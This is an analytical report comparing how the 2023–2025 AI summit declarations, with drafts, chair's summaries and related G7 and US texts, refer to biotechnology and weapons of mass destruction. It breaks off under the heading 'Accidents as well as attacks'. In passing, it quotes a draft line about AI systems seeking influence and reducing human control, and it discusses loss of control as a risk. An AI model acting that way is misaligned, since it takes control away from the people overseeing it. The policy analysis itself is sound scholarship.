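# What the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris AI summit declarations say about weapons of mass destruction

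## What are these summit texts, and how do such texts name a weapon?

The AI summits are international meetings at which governments, companies and researchers discuss the benefits and dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). The first three took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024 and in Paris in February 2025. At each summit, a group of governments endorsed a joint text. These texts cover public services, jobs, energy and scientific research, but contain very little about weapons, and that content changed from one summit to the next. The governments at Bletchley voiced concern about risks in "biotechnology", their ministers in Seoul named chemical and biological weapons, and the signatories in Paris mentioned neither biotechnology nor those weapons.

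A small difference in wording between two texts may be due to a change of mind, but it may equally be due to a change of signatories or a compromise over a draft. To tell which, the reader needs to know who issued each text, who had to agree to it, and what words governments normally use for weapons of mass destruction.

### The three summits

The United Kingdom hosted the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that about 150 people attended from governments, companies, universities and civil society. They discussed "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models and some narrower systems that could do harm. In its introduction to the summit, the UK government had singled out two dangers, which were deliberate misuse of an AI system to cause harm and loss of control over the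 system itself. Its examples of misuse included biological attacks. Participants agreed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the European Union (EU) and 28 countries, including China and the United States, under the heading "countries represented" rather than "signatories". New Zealand joined in October 2024.

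The Republic of Korea and the UK chaired the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, and added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda alongside safety. Governments agreed three texts there, which all appear in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). On the first day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Declaration and its annex on cooperation in safety science. On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU agreed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, the only one of the three texts that mentions weapons. The UK government (2024) noted in its closing press release that China took part in person, but China is not among the 27 countries.

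France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. The organisers gave it a broader scope than the earlier summits. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists five topics: AI for the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) names 57 states as signatories (on 58 lines, since Estonia appears twice). It also names international organisations, research institutes, campaign groups and one company, Hugging Face. The French presidency told reporters that more countries might still sign, and two days later Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment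 to Sustainable AI* (2025) gave the number as 61. The United States and the UK did not sign.

### Declarations, statements, summaries and commitments

A summit usually produces several documents, and they differ in authority. A leaders' declaration is issued in the name of heads of state and government. A ministerial statement is issued in the name of their ministers and is often more detailed. In Seoul, the ministers sought "actionable items to implement" the three priorities that the leaders had discussed the day before. The Bletchley Declaration fits neither label exactly, since it is issued in the name of "countries" rather than office-holders. More importantly for this report, every government on its list accepted the whole text.

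Unlike a declaration, a chair's summary doesn't need the other governments' approval. The host writes it and issues it in its own name. The UK's summary of Bletchley contains much that the declaration lacks, including eight "more ambitious policies" that participants wanted to take up again later. One was that governments might, in certain circumstances, presume a model dangerous until someone has shown it to be safe. The UK attributed such ideas to "multiple participants" or to nobody. A chair's summary is therefore decent evidence of what participants discussed, as the host heard it, but it doesn't reliably show what any particular state accepted.

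Some summit texts are hybrids, such as the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement in which the host recorded the outcome of a discussion on the second day at Bletchley. Ten countries, the EU and ten companies discussed how to test new models for national security, safety and societal risks. Those ten countries and the EU were also the only parties to the leaders' declaration agreed in Seoul six months later. China attended Bletchley but did not join the testing discussion or the Seoul declaration.

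Companies also make commitments. In Seoul, 16 of them promised to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their models, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. Others had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The leaders in Seoul "note" these commitments in their declaration but do not make them themselves, so what a company writes about weapons cannot count as the language of a state.

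### How governments draft a joint text

Officials do most of this work before the summit opens. The host circulates a draft, other governments comment, the host revises it, and each government decides whether to endorse the result. Governments negotiated all three texts in private, but the EU left written records because the European Commission needs approval from the Council of the EU, which is made up of member state governments, before it can endorse such a text on the Union's behalf.

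The Austrian Parliament's *Commission's intention to coordinate the Member States' positions* (2023), an entry in its register of EU documents, shows that a "final version of the communiqué" for Bletchley was before the Council of the European Union on 25 October 2023, a week before the summit. A written vote opened two days later. Every delegation had voted in favour by five in the afternoon on 30 October, according to the Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2023). These dates make it harder to attribute the word "biotechnology" to discussions at the summit itself.

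The process was faster for Seoul. On 8 May 2024 the Commission showed the member states drafts of all three government texts and invited written comments, and on 13 May it returned with revised versions. The Council of the European Union's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement* (2024) records that the organisers told the Commission only at a late stage that they wanted signed documents. The paper also includes a request that the member states accept further changes before the summit, provided that these did not change the substance and intent of the EU's positions.

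For the Paris statement, the Commission brought drafts to a Council working party on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 and submitted a final version on 4 February, but the text changed again before publication. In the 7 February text, preserved in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the participants claimed to have "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the statement published four days later, they instead "take notes of efforts and discussions" in other international forums, which is a much weaker claim.

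The Council's papers show that delegations commented and that the drafts changed afterwards, but not which government asked for which words, or why. In this report, an explanation is documented if an official record shows it, reported if a journalist or participant has given it, and inferred if someone has worked it out from the dates, drafts and lists of names. The late change in the Paris text is documented, but from these papers alone, any motive for it would be an inference.

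The participating states do not decide the outcome by vote. A government that dislikes a sentence can ask for a different one and, if refused, decline to sign. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that, after Paris, a spokesperson for the British prime minister said the UK would join only initiatives that served its national interest. A host can respond to an objection by softening the wording until the objector accepts it, or by keeping the wording and going ahead without the objector. The Bletchley and Seoul texts contain many phrases that suit the first approach, such as "as appropriate" and "may include". Because a blunter text may have had fewer parties to satisfy, a comparison of the wording also needs to compare the lists of signatories.

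Summit texts tend strongly towards wording that every government can accept. However, a government may still sign a text containing a phrase it dislikes, because the text is not legally binding and the government does not want to stand out as the only one that refused.

### What "non-binding" means

EU papers list the texts of all three summits as "non-binding instruments". States use such instruments to declare a political intention without creating a legal duty, so courts cannot enforce them. If a government ignores one, other governments can criticize it for breaking a promise, but they have no other sanction.

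Such a text can be hard to distinguish from a treaty. The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, is working on the question, and in June 2026 Fife (2026) presented five draft conclusions from its drafting committee. According to the legal research centre ICLRC, the purpose is to help states tell the two kinds of agreement apart, not to turn one into the other.

Governments take non-binding texts seriously. In July 2016, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed the Council's authority over them, according to the Council of the European Union's *Follow up to Judgment in Case C-660/13* (2017). The Council concluded that it must give explicit permission both before negotiations open and before anyone signs for the Union.

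### The vocabulary of weapons control

Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) are nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons. The grouping dates from 1948, when a UN commission on conventional armaments had to decide which weapons were outside its remit. The abbreviation CBRN, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, covers the same four classes, but officials also use it for hazards other than weapons. An accidental leak from a chemical plant, for example, can be a CBRN incident. Neither term appears in any of the three summit texts.

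Two treaties ban the weapons that the ministers named in Seoul. States that join the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any they hold. An international organisation in The Hague inspects them. States that join the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, or equipment to deliver them as weapons. This treaty has no inspectorate. Both treaties are primarily promises between states, but each also requires its members to take measures at home.

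The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) covers non-state actors, defining such an actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State". Every state must refrain from helping these actors to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It must also pass and enforce laws that forbid them to make, acquire or use these weapons, and control the relevant materials through accounting, physical protection, border checks and export licences. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) explains that the resolution is legally binding on all UN members because the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. It therefore applies even to members that have joined neither convention.

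The resolution's wording can help in reading summit texts. Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, pointed out that the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" has no operational role in it. The phrase occurs once, in the preamble. Where the Council imposed duties, it listed the weapons by name, and radiological weapons are not on the list. This binding text, too, was shaped by those who could block it, and Datan described how it evolved into something that the Council's five permanent members could agree on.

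### Four questions and a scale

Summit sentences are long and hedged, and two of them can look alike while committing governments to quite different things. Four questions, put to each text in the same order, make them comparable:

1. Which weapon, or which field of science, does the text name?
2. Whose act do the drafters fear: a state's, a non-state actor's, or that of the AI system itself?
3. What part does AI play? It may give advice, speed up research or act on its own.
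4. What do the governments undertake to do?

Here is an invented example: "We are concerned that advanced AI systems could help terrorist groups to build radiological weapons, and we encourage developers to test for this." The weapon is radiological. The sentence is about terrorist groups, so it doesn't cover a state's weapons programme or an AI system that escapes human control. It mentions AI helping to build the weapon, but not to use it. The governments commit to almost nothing, since they only encourage developers to do the testing.

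The answers to the first and last questions determine where a text falls on a four-step scale of explicitness. Small changes to a sentence can move the text from one step to another.

| Step | What the text contains | The invented sentence, redrafted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Silence | "We are committed to safe and trustworthy AI." |
| 2 | A scientific field | "We are concerned about the misuse of advanced AI systems in nuclear science." |
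| 3 | A named weapon | "We are concerned that advanced AI systems could help terrorist groups to build radiological weapons, and we encourage developers to test for this." |
| 4 | A named weapon with a duty to act | "We are concerned that advanced AI systems could help terrorist groups to build radiological weapons, and we will require developers to test for this." |

In a non-binding text, the "duty" on the top step can only be a political undertaking, so the scale measures how plainly governments wrote, not whether a court could hold them to it. The undertaking must also concern the weapon in question. A general promise elsewhere in the text to cooperate on AI safety does not count, and neither does a reminder of existing treaty obligations, since it adds no new ones. Resolution 1540 is on the fourth step and is also legally binding. A low place on the scale does not prove that governments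 were unworried, because a government may fear biological weapons a great deal and still accept a text that names only a science if the others will sign nothing stronger.

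## What does the Bletchley Declaration say about biotechnology?

The word "biotechnology" appears once in the Bletchley Declaration, in the fourth of its ten paragraphs. The first three paragraphs cover the benefits of AI, its everyday uses and familiar problems such as bias and privacy. In the fourth, the governments define frontier AI, explain why it worries them, name the fields where they worry most and describe how bad the harm could be. The words "weapon", "chemical" and "nuclear" do not appear in the text that the UK government published.

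### Which AI systems the governments had in mind

The governments define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that could perform a wide variety of tasks and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The UK government, which hosted the summit, had used almost the same words in its introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). The Declaration adds "including foundation models", meaning models trained on such broad data that developers can adapt them to many purposes.

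Under this definition, a model counts as frontier AI if it is as good as the best models, whether or not it is dangerous. Bristows' *The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI*, a law firm's briefing, traces much of the summit's focus to a July 2023 paper by researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft and other organisations. The researchers instead reserved the term for foundation models with "dangerous capabilities" that could pose severe risks to public safety. One of their examples was a model that enables non-experts to design new biochemical weapons. The Bletchley governments mentioned no particular harm in their definition and left the harms to later sentences of the declaration.

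The word "today's" is also ambiguous. If it means November 2023, the threshold is roughly the capability of OpenAI's GPT-4, then among the most advanced models, and more models meet it every year. If the threshold rises with the technology, only the newest models count. Two governments testing "frontier" models for biological risks could therefore test very different sets of models.

The part of the definition that matters most for biology is its inclusion of "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". Narrow AI performs a single task or a small set of tasks. Before the summit, the UK government explained that it wanted to discuss such systems because nobody could know how narrow or general the riskiest future systems would be, or how much risk would come from general models using narrow ones as tools.

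Biological design tools are the obvious candidates. AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and RFDiffusion, which generates designs for new ones, are narrow models that can't do unrelated tasks such as holding a conversation. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper published a week before the summit, left powerful narrow systems out of its main scope but warned about these two. According to the paper, narrow tools could already support the engineering of biological agents with combinations of desired properties. Their developers often release them openly, which makes safeguards hard to apply, and a general-purpose model can operate them for a user who lacks the skill.

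Whether the Declaration covers these tools depends on how one reads the definition. A design tool that could help someone make a pathogen more harmful seems to fit the clause on narrow systems, but the governments did not explain what makes such a system "relevant". The requirement to match today's most advanced models comes after that clause, so it may apply to narrow systems too, and it is hard to see how anyone would compare a protein-design tool with GPT-4. A government that wanted to regulate biological design tools could cite the Declaration in support, but one that did not could argue that the definition leaves them out.

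### Misuse, control and catastrophic harm

After the definition, the governments say that substantial risks "may arise" from "potential intentional misuse" or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The UK, which hosted the summit, had singled out the same two dangers beforehand.

The Declaration does not say who might commit intentional misuse. It could be a terrorist group, a lone graduate student or a state's own weapons laboratory. Other accounts of the summit are more specific. The UK government wrote of a "bad actor" in its introduction and wanted the summit to help combat misuse by non-state actors. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the talks on misuse as primarily about non-state actors. The Declaration has no such restriction, so on its face it also covers misuse by states,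 though nothing in it shows that any government intended this.

The next sentence attributes both problems partly to the models' capabilities being "not fully understood" and therefore hard to predict. This explains loss of control better than misuse, since a terrorist could misuse a model even if its developers fully understood it. If poor understanding causes much of the trouble, research is the natural remedy, and research is most of what the governments go on to promise. In the last sentence of the paragraph, they call it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of the risks and of possible actions, but they do not call the actions themselves urgent.

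The Bletchley Declaration's strongest warning is of potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", arising from the most significant capabilities of "these AI models". It does not set a number of deaths or level of damage at which harm becomes catastrophic. The sentence before the warning expresses concern about biotechnology, so a reader may reasonably connect the two, but the governments agreed only that frontier models could do catastrophic harm in some way, not specifically through biology.

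### What "biotechnology" takes in

In the Bletchley Declaration, the governments say they are "especially concerned by such risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology". "Such risks" means misuse and problems of control. The governments treat disinformation separately, as a risk that frontier AI may "amplify".

The Declaration does not define biotechnology. The word usually means using living organisms, or parts of them, to make products such as vaccines, crops and industrial enzymes. Most of this work is harmless, and much of it serves health and food security, which the governments mention earlier in the text among the benefits they hope for.

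Counter-terrorism officials, laboratory inspectors and medicines regulators could all read the Bletchley Declaration's sentence on biotechnology as a reference to their own work. If a group used a chatbot to help engineer a pathogen and released it in a city, that would plainly be intentional misuse. It would be harder to classify an accident in which a dangerous microbe escaped from a university laboratory because an AI system had written a faulty procedure, or a company's test of an AI-designed gene therapy that injured patients. Nobody would have meant any harm in these two cases, and no system would have dramatically escaped human control. But the AI systems would not have done what their users intended, and the declaration's next sentence expressly includes unintentional harm.

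The Declaration's pairing of biotechnology with cybersecurity is slightly odd, because biotechnology is the name of an industry. Cybersecurity is the protection of computers against attack, so a risk in that field is easily understood as a risk of attack. The equivalent term for biology is "biosecurity", the protection of people, animals and plants against harmful biological agents. The organisers also used that term. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries of the first day's roundtables, describes the session on misuse as covering "risks to biosecurity and cybersecurity".

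The word "biotechnology" does not cover most weapons of mass destruction. It might cover a toxin taken from a plant or a bacterium, but it does not cover a nerve agent made in a chemical factory, or nuclear and radiological weapons. The words "such as" make the declaration's list open-ended, so it can include chemistry and nuclear science, but it can also include aviation and banking. The phrase therefore doesn't show that the governments had chemical or nuclear weapons in mind.

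The sentence also doesn't specify what AI would contribute. The UK government's discussion paper described how a model could offer scientific knowledge tailored to the user and instructions for laboratory work, help to design experiments and find out why they had failed, or send commands to laboratory robots. The paper also noted that experts disagreed about the size of the risk, that studies had not yet checked whether a model gave more help than an ordinary web search, and that significant barriers to novel laboratory work remained. The Declaration leaves out these doubts too, and only names biotechnology as a field that concerns governments.

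The roundtable summaries, published on the same day as the Declaration, were plainer. François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's innovation minister, chaired the session on misuse. According to its summary, GPT-4 and equivalent systems make it "slightly easier for less sophisticated bad actors to carry out attacks", and designing biological or chemical weapons is one of the examples. Because this statement specifies the weapons, who might seek them and how AI would help, it would have reached the third step of the scale of explicitness introduced above if it had appeared in a joint text of the governments. But the UK government issued the summaries as chair, after discussing the points with those who had led each session, and not on behalf of the participating governments.

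The Declaration gives much less detail on the same four questions. It names a scientific field but no weapon. It identifies no actor, although "intentional misuse" implies one. It doesn't describe anything a person or an AI system might do that would make biotechnology dangerous. Its commitments cover frontier AI in general, and none is specific to biology. This puts it on the second step, a scientific field. *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* (Woollacott, 2023), an article in the trade publication ITPro, reported that some early readers wanted the text as a whole to be more specific.

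### The draft of 16 October 2023

On 19 October, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) quoted parts of an earlier version of the declaration in the Bloomberg article *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable of "catastrophic harm"*. That draft was dated 16 October and was circulating among the attendees. The National printed several of the same passages but credited Bloomberg, so it does not confirm them independently. The draft's wording is therefore known only from press reports, and only for the passages the journalists chose to quote.

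| Subject | Draft of 16 October 2023, as reported | Declaration of 1 November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | "in some cases specific narrow AI that could exhibit dangerous capabilities" | "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm" |
| Misuse and control | "The most significant of these risks arise from" | "Substantial risks may arise from" |
| Meaning of control | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
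| Fields of concern | Cybersecurity and biotechnology (Bloomberg's paraphrase) | "cybersecurity and biotechnology" |
| Scale of harm | "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Origin of harm | "the most dangerous capabilities of these AI models" | "the most significant capabilities of these AI models" |
| Developers' responsibility | For "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous" capabilities | For systems that are "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" |
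| Testing | "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |
| General principle | AI "must be" safe and trustworthy | AI "should be" safe and trustworthy |

The most consistent change was the removal of the word "dangerous", which occurs four times in the passages that Bloomberg quoted and nowhere in the final text. In most places the drafters replaced it with a near equivalent, such as "potentially harmful". But in the final text the catastrophic harm stems from the models' "most significant capabilities", a phrase that could also describe a beneficial capability, such as finding new medicines. Removing "dangerous" also took the text further from the July 2023 research paper, which used the term "dangerous capabilities". *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), the UK government's press release announcing the agreement, still attributed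 the phrase "potentially dangerous frontier AI capabilities" to the Declaration.

The governments also removed a ranking of risks and made the verb more cautious. The draft says that the most significant frontier risks "arise" from misuse and problems of control, whereas the Declaration says that substantial risks "may arise" from them. Removing the ranking leaves room for a government that considers other risks at least as important.

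The final declaration dropped the draft's reference to AI systems that seek to gain influence and reduce human control. This was the only passage in the draft that described an actor doing something specific. The final wording describes a mismatch between a system and human intent, but not what the system would do. The idea remained in the UK government's discussion paper of 25 October, but as a concern of "some experts" that others contested.

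Not every edit weakened the text. Changing "significant" harm to "serious" harm left the wording at least as strong, and the drafters may have done so only to avoid using "significant" twice in one sentence, although this is an inference. The final text also kept "catastrophic", which Bloomberg presented as the label that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was pushing for.

The draft and the final declaration both name biotechnology beside cybersecurity as a concern, so both are on the second step of the scale. Late negotiations changed how the governments described the danger of AI in general, but nothing in Bloomberg's account suggests that they removed a reference to biological weapons. The wording could also have changed before 16 October, since the prime minister's two representatives for the summit, Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, had begun discussions with other countries in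 early September.

These edits probably took only nine days. The "final version" in the Austrian Parliament's register is dated 25 October, and a separate document seen by Bloomberg gave the same day as the target for settling the wording. After that, the EU's member states had little opportunity to ask for changes. The Council of the European Union's *Summary record* (2023) shows that their ambassadors did not discuss the text. The Council then asked each government to answer "YES or NO" in its *Written procedure to approve the negotiations and endorse the communiqué* (2023). Governments could attach a statement, but they could not use the form to propose amendments.

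Bloomberg's report contains one clue to what the European Commission wanted. Milligan and Deutsch wrote that, according to the draft and the papers circulating with it, the EU hoped any agreed approach would be in line with its own AI legislation, with a focus on misuse in cyber-attacks and on advanced systems that escape control. They did not list biology among the EU's wishes or link any government to a particular change in wording.

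### What the governments undertook to do

The Declaration contains no commitment specific to biotechnology, so any commitment on biological risks must come from the governments' general commitments on frontier AI in the later paragraphs. In those paragraphs, the governments resolve to cooperate more closely to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks. They then set a two-item agenda for themselves.

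One item in the Declaration is to identify "AI safety risks of shared concern" and build a shared scientific understanding of them. For biology, this could mean comparing evidence on how much a model helps someone who wants to make a pathogen. The governments also resolve to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. A paper that accompanied the October draft had proposed an annual "state of the science" report by academics nominated by the participating countries, but the Declaration doesn't mention one. The UK had also hoped for follow-up meetings every six months, according to a person Bloomberg interviewed, but the governments wrote only that they looked forward to meeting again in 2024.

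The other item is to build "respective risk-based policies across our countries", where "respective" means that each government makes its own policy. Governments are to collaborate "as appropriate" and accept that their approaches may differ with national circumstances and laws. The Declaration also notes that countries might classify risks according to those circumstances. One country could therefore put biological misuse in its highest risk category while another had no such category, and both would be acting within the Declaration.

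This second item also covers better ways to evaluate models, tools for safety testing and more expertise within government. This item and a passage on companies are the closest the governments came to a practical measure against biological misuse. The declaration says that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for making their systems safe, including by testing them. It also encourages "all relevant actors" to be open about their plans to measure and reduce potentially harmful capabilities. A developer could respond by testing whether its model gives dangerous help with biology, but the governments did not promise to require such a test or to carry one out themselves.

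The governments also did not specify where any joint action would take place. The phrase "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives" occurs four times in the Declaration. The regular meetings of states under the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention would fit that description, but so would many bodies that do not deal with weapons. The governments named neither the convention nor Resolution 1540. In its account of the outcome, the UK government claimed only that the Declaration committed countries to collaborate further on a shared, evidence-based understanding of the risks, which the text supports.

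Suppose a participating government had learned, a few months after Bletchley, that a new model gave real help to people trying to make a pathogen. Telling the other governments would fit the Declaration's agenda of shared understanding, but the Declaration does not require it. Under what it had agreed, the government could pass a law, fund a study, issue advice to the developer, or decide that, in its national circumstances, the risk did not call for a new policy.

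## Why does it say "biotechnology" and not "biological weapons"?

The available records of the talks don't explain why the Bletchley declaration says "biotechnology", so any explanation is an inference. Four are plausible. The text had to be acceptable to China, India and Brazil as well as the UK's allies. Governments may not have wanted to interfere with the treaty bodies that already deal with biological weapons. They may have wanted a word that covered accidents as well as attacks. Or the UK may have chosen a mild word at the outset, before anyone had objected to a stronger one.

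### When the word entered the text

The draft of 16 October 2023 already mentioned cybersecurity and biotechnology together. If the UK ever proposed a stronger phrase, it was probably dropped before then. That could have happened in the roughly six weeks after British officials started talking to other governments in early September.

The best hint that the UK's first draft said "biological weapons" is a Guardian report from 25 September 2023, *No 10 To Warn About Risks Of Using AI In Bioweapon Creation*. Stacey and Milmo (2023) reported that British officials were touring the world to build consensus on a joint statement about the dangers of AI, and that fears of criminals or terrorists using AI to cause mass destruction would dominate the summit. This shows what the UK was worried about, but it could have had that worry and still put "biotechnology" in its first draft.

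EU records make the later part of the timetable better documented. According to the Council of the European Union, member states received the "final version" on 25 October, opened a written vote on 27 October and approved the text on 30 October. The Austrian Parliament's register lists the document as LIMITE, a marking that restricts its circulation, so outsiders cannot compare the text that the member states approved with the one published on 1 November. No available evidence suggests that anyone negotiated a weapons phrase out of the text at any stage, although in principle someone could have inserted one after 16 October and someone else could have removed it before the summit.

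### Texts that fewer governments had to accept

The Declaration had to satisfy 28 countries and the EU. CSIS listed nine countries, including China, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, that belonged to none of three established groups that discuss AI policy: the G7, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Global Partnership on AI. Inviting China was the most delicate decision. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US research institute, called it politically challenging but correct, because the UK needed China's help with potentially catastrophic harms even though some of China's interests in AI differed greatly from those of democracies. After the effort of bringing these countries together, the UK had good reason to avoid a dispute over wording.

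No available report identifies a government that objected, for any reason, to the words "biological weapons". Some might have objected because the governments wrote of "intentional misuse" without naming a culprit, and "biological weapons" beside it could have read as a comment on states' own weapons programmes.

Two texts dated 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, allow a rough test. In both, governments that would soon endorse the Bletchley Declaration wrote about the same danger but needed fewer partners to agree.

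One is the G7's voluntary *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. In the first of its eleven actions, the G7 leaders ask developers to test their systems and to devote attention, "as appropriate", to a list of risks that begins with "Chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear risks". As an example, they say that AI can "lower barriers to entry" for anyone who wants to develop, design, acquire or use weapons, including "non-state actors". The Bletchley governments didn't specify the weapons, any group that might seek them or how AI would help.

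The other text is President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register. No foreign government had to approve it. The order defines a "dual-use foundation model" partly by the dangerous tasks it could perform or could easily be modified to perform. The first example is "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" CBRN weapons, and the order spells out all four kinds. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards. According to CSIS, the order also required reporting for models above a certain level of computing power, and set a lower level for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

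The G7 governments explicitly named the biological weapons risk in these two texts, published that week, so neither ignorance of the risk nor a general reluctance to mention it in public can explain the Bletchley wording. On 30 October, EU member states finished approving the Bletchley text, which presumably contained "biotechnology" by then. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) confirms that its president, Ursula von der Leyen, also subscribed to the G7 leaders' statement, so the EU evidently accepted both wordings.

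All this fits the idea that the wider membership produced the milder word. Twenty-one countries at Bletchley did not belong to the G7, and any of them might have preferred "biotechnology". But the texts also differ in purpose. The G7 leaders were telling developers what to test for, and Biden's officials were deciding which models to regulate. Both tasks require a more precise term, because nobody can design a test for "biotechnology". The governments at Bletchley were describing a shared concern in a short declaration, so a general word was enough.

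The US order is some evidence against the idea that membership was decisive. Section 2(a), a statement of general principles, refers to AI's "most pressing security risks" and lists "biotechnology, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, and other national security dangers" as examples. The governments at Bletchley also named the first two fields, but China had no say in the US text. The order names CBRN weapons only later, among the definitions. So even a government writing alone used the milder word when stating its principles, and kept the explicit term for its rules.

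### What the UK published as chair

The UK issued three documents about the summit in its own name as chair. It did not need China's approval for any of them, so they are another test of whether the list of participants determined the wording.

| Text | Whose agreement it needed | How it refers to the danger |
|---|---|---|
| G7 code of conduct, 30 October | Seven countries and the EU | CBRN risks, including weapons development |
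| US executive order, 30 October | No foreign government | "biotechnology" in the principles, CBRN weapons in a definition |
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November | 28 countries and the EU | "biotechnology" |
| Roundtable summaries, 1 November | The UK issued them after discussing the points with the session chairs | "designing biological or chemical weapons" |
| Safety-testing statement, 2 November | The UK issued it, on behalf of a session of ten countries, the EU and ten companies | "national security, safety and societal risks" |
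| Chair's summary of the summit | The UK alone | "misuse", with no mention of biology or chemistry |

Only one of the three texts that did not need the consent of China, India or Brazil mentions weapons. If the need for that consent had kept weapons out of the Declaration, the other two would probably mention them as well.

The UK government used the phrase "biological or chemical weapons" in its roundtable summaries, which it published on the same day as the Declaration. Chinese participants were at the summit, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired a different roundtable, on unpredictable advances in AI. The UK was evidently not afraid that the phrase itself would offend its guests. It could have kept the phrase out of the Declaration because it expected objections to it in a joint text, but the summaries don't establish that it did.

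The range of countries involved doesn't easily explain why the safety-testing statement also leaves out weapons. That session had a smaller and more like-minded group, which included all the G7 members, Australia, the Republic of Korea and Singapore, but not China, India or Brazil. Only three days earlier, the G7 leaders had asked developers to test for CBRN risks. Yet in the statement on testing, the UK government referred only to "certain critical domains", and gave national security, public safety and significant harm to society as examples. One possible reason is that the participants were mainly settling who should test models and when, and left the methods for later. The companies in the room may also have had views on the wording.

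The membership explanation fits the chair's summary less well. The UK government's ten-page summary covers election interference, bias, market monopolies and the environment. It reports that participants considered misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing", but it gives no biological or chemical example of misuse. So even when the UK could choose the wording itself, it sometimes left out these weapons. The list of participants may have affected the Declaration's wording, but it cannot explain the pattern across all these texts.

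### Existing disarmament bodies

States already discuss biological and chemical weapons at meetings under the two conventions. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the secretariat of the chemical weapons organisation was already helping to counter threats from non-state actors in 2023. A government might reasonably have argued that a technology summit should leave the subject to such bodies.

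China's position makes this plausible without confirming it. According to a UN meeting record, China backed the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention in the General Assembly's disarmament committee that autumn and welcomed a new working group on strengthening it. It also encouraged scientists and others to adopt a voluntary code of conduct, the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines. China therefore had no obvious reason to reject a sentence deploring biological weapons, but it might have preferred to discuss them under the convention, where it was already taking part in the work.

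In its commentary on the summit, CSIS describes biosecurity as an area of common focus and argues that consensus on measures against dangerous biological agents "should be reasonably easy to reach", because every country represented at Bletchley was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention. This is doubtful for Israel, which attended the summit and has long stayed outside the convention, but correct for China, India and Brazil. Membership also doesn't guarantee consensus, since a state can accept a ban on biological weapons and still dispute what an AI summit should say about them.

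In its introduction to the summit, the UK government promised that the event would complement other work and not duplicate it. But it was referring to work on misinformation, bias and automation in bodies such as the Council of Europe. It did not mention the weapons conventions, and it listed biological attacks among the risks that the summit would focus on. This suggests that the UK considered the subject well within the summit's scope.

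The Declaration could have mentioned biological weapons and still deferred to another forum, with half a sentence and a reference to the Biological Weapons Convention. The UK government's chair's summary treated the military use of AI this way. It noted that participants had raised the subject, although it was not the main one, and that the UK and other nations welcomed a separate summit on it, held in February 2023.

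A simpler version of this explanation is that arms-control officials had little to do with the text. The Council of the European Union addressed its voting notice to groups dealing with telecoms, justice, cyber security, data protection, policing, competitiveness and external relations, among others. None of the codes on the notice stands for disarmament or non-proliferation. People who work on digital policy are used to listing "domains" in which a technology may cause trouble, and they have less reason than weapons specialists to worry about the difference between biotechnology and a biological weapon. But this is only a guess based on the EU's distribution list, and the UK wrote the draft.

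### Accidents as well as attacks

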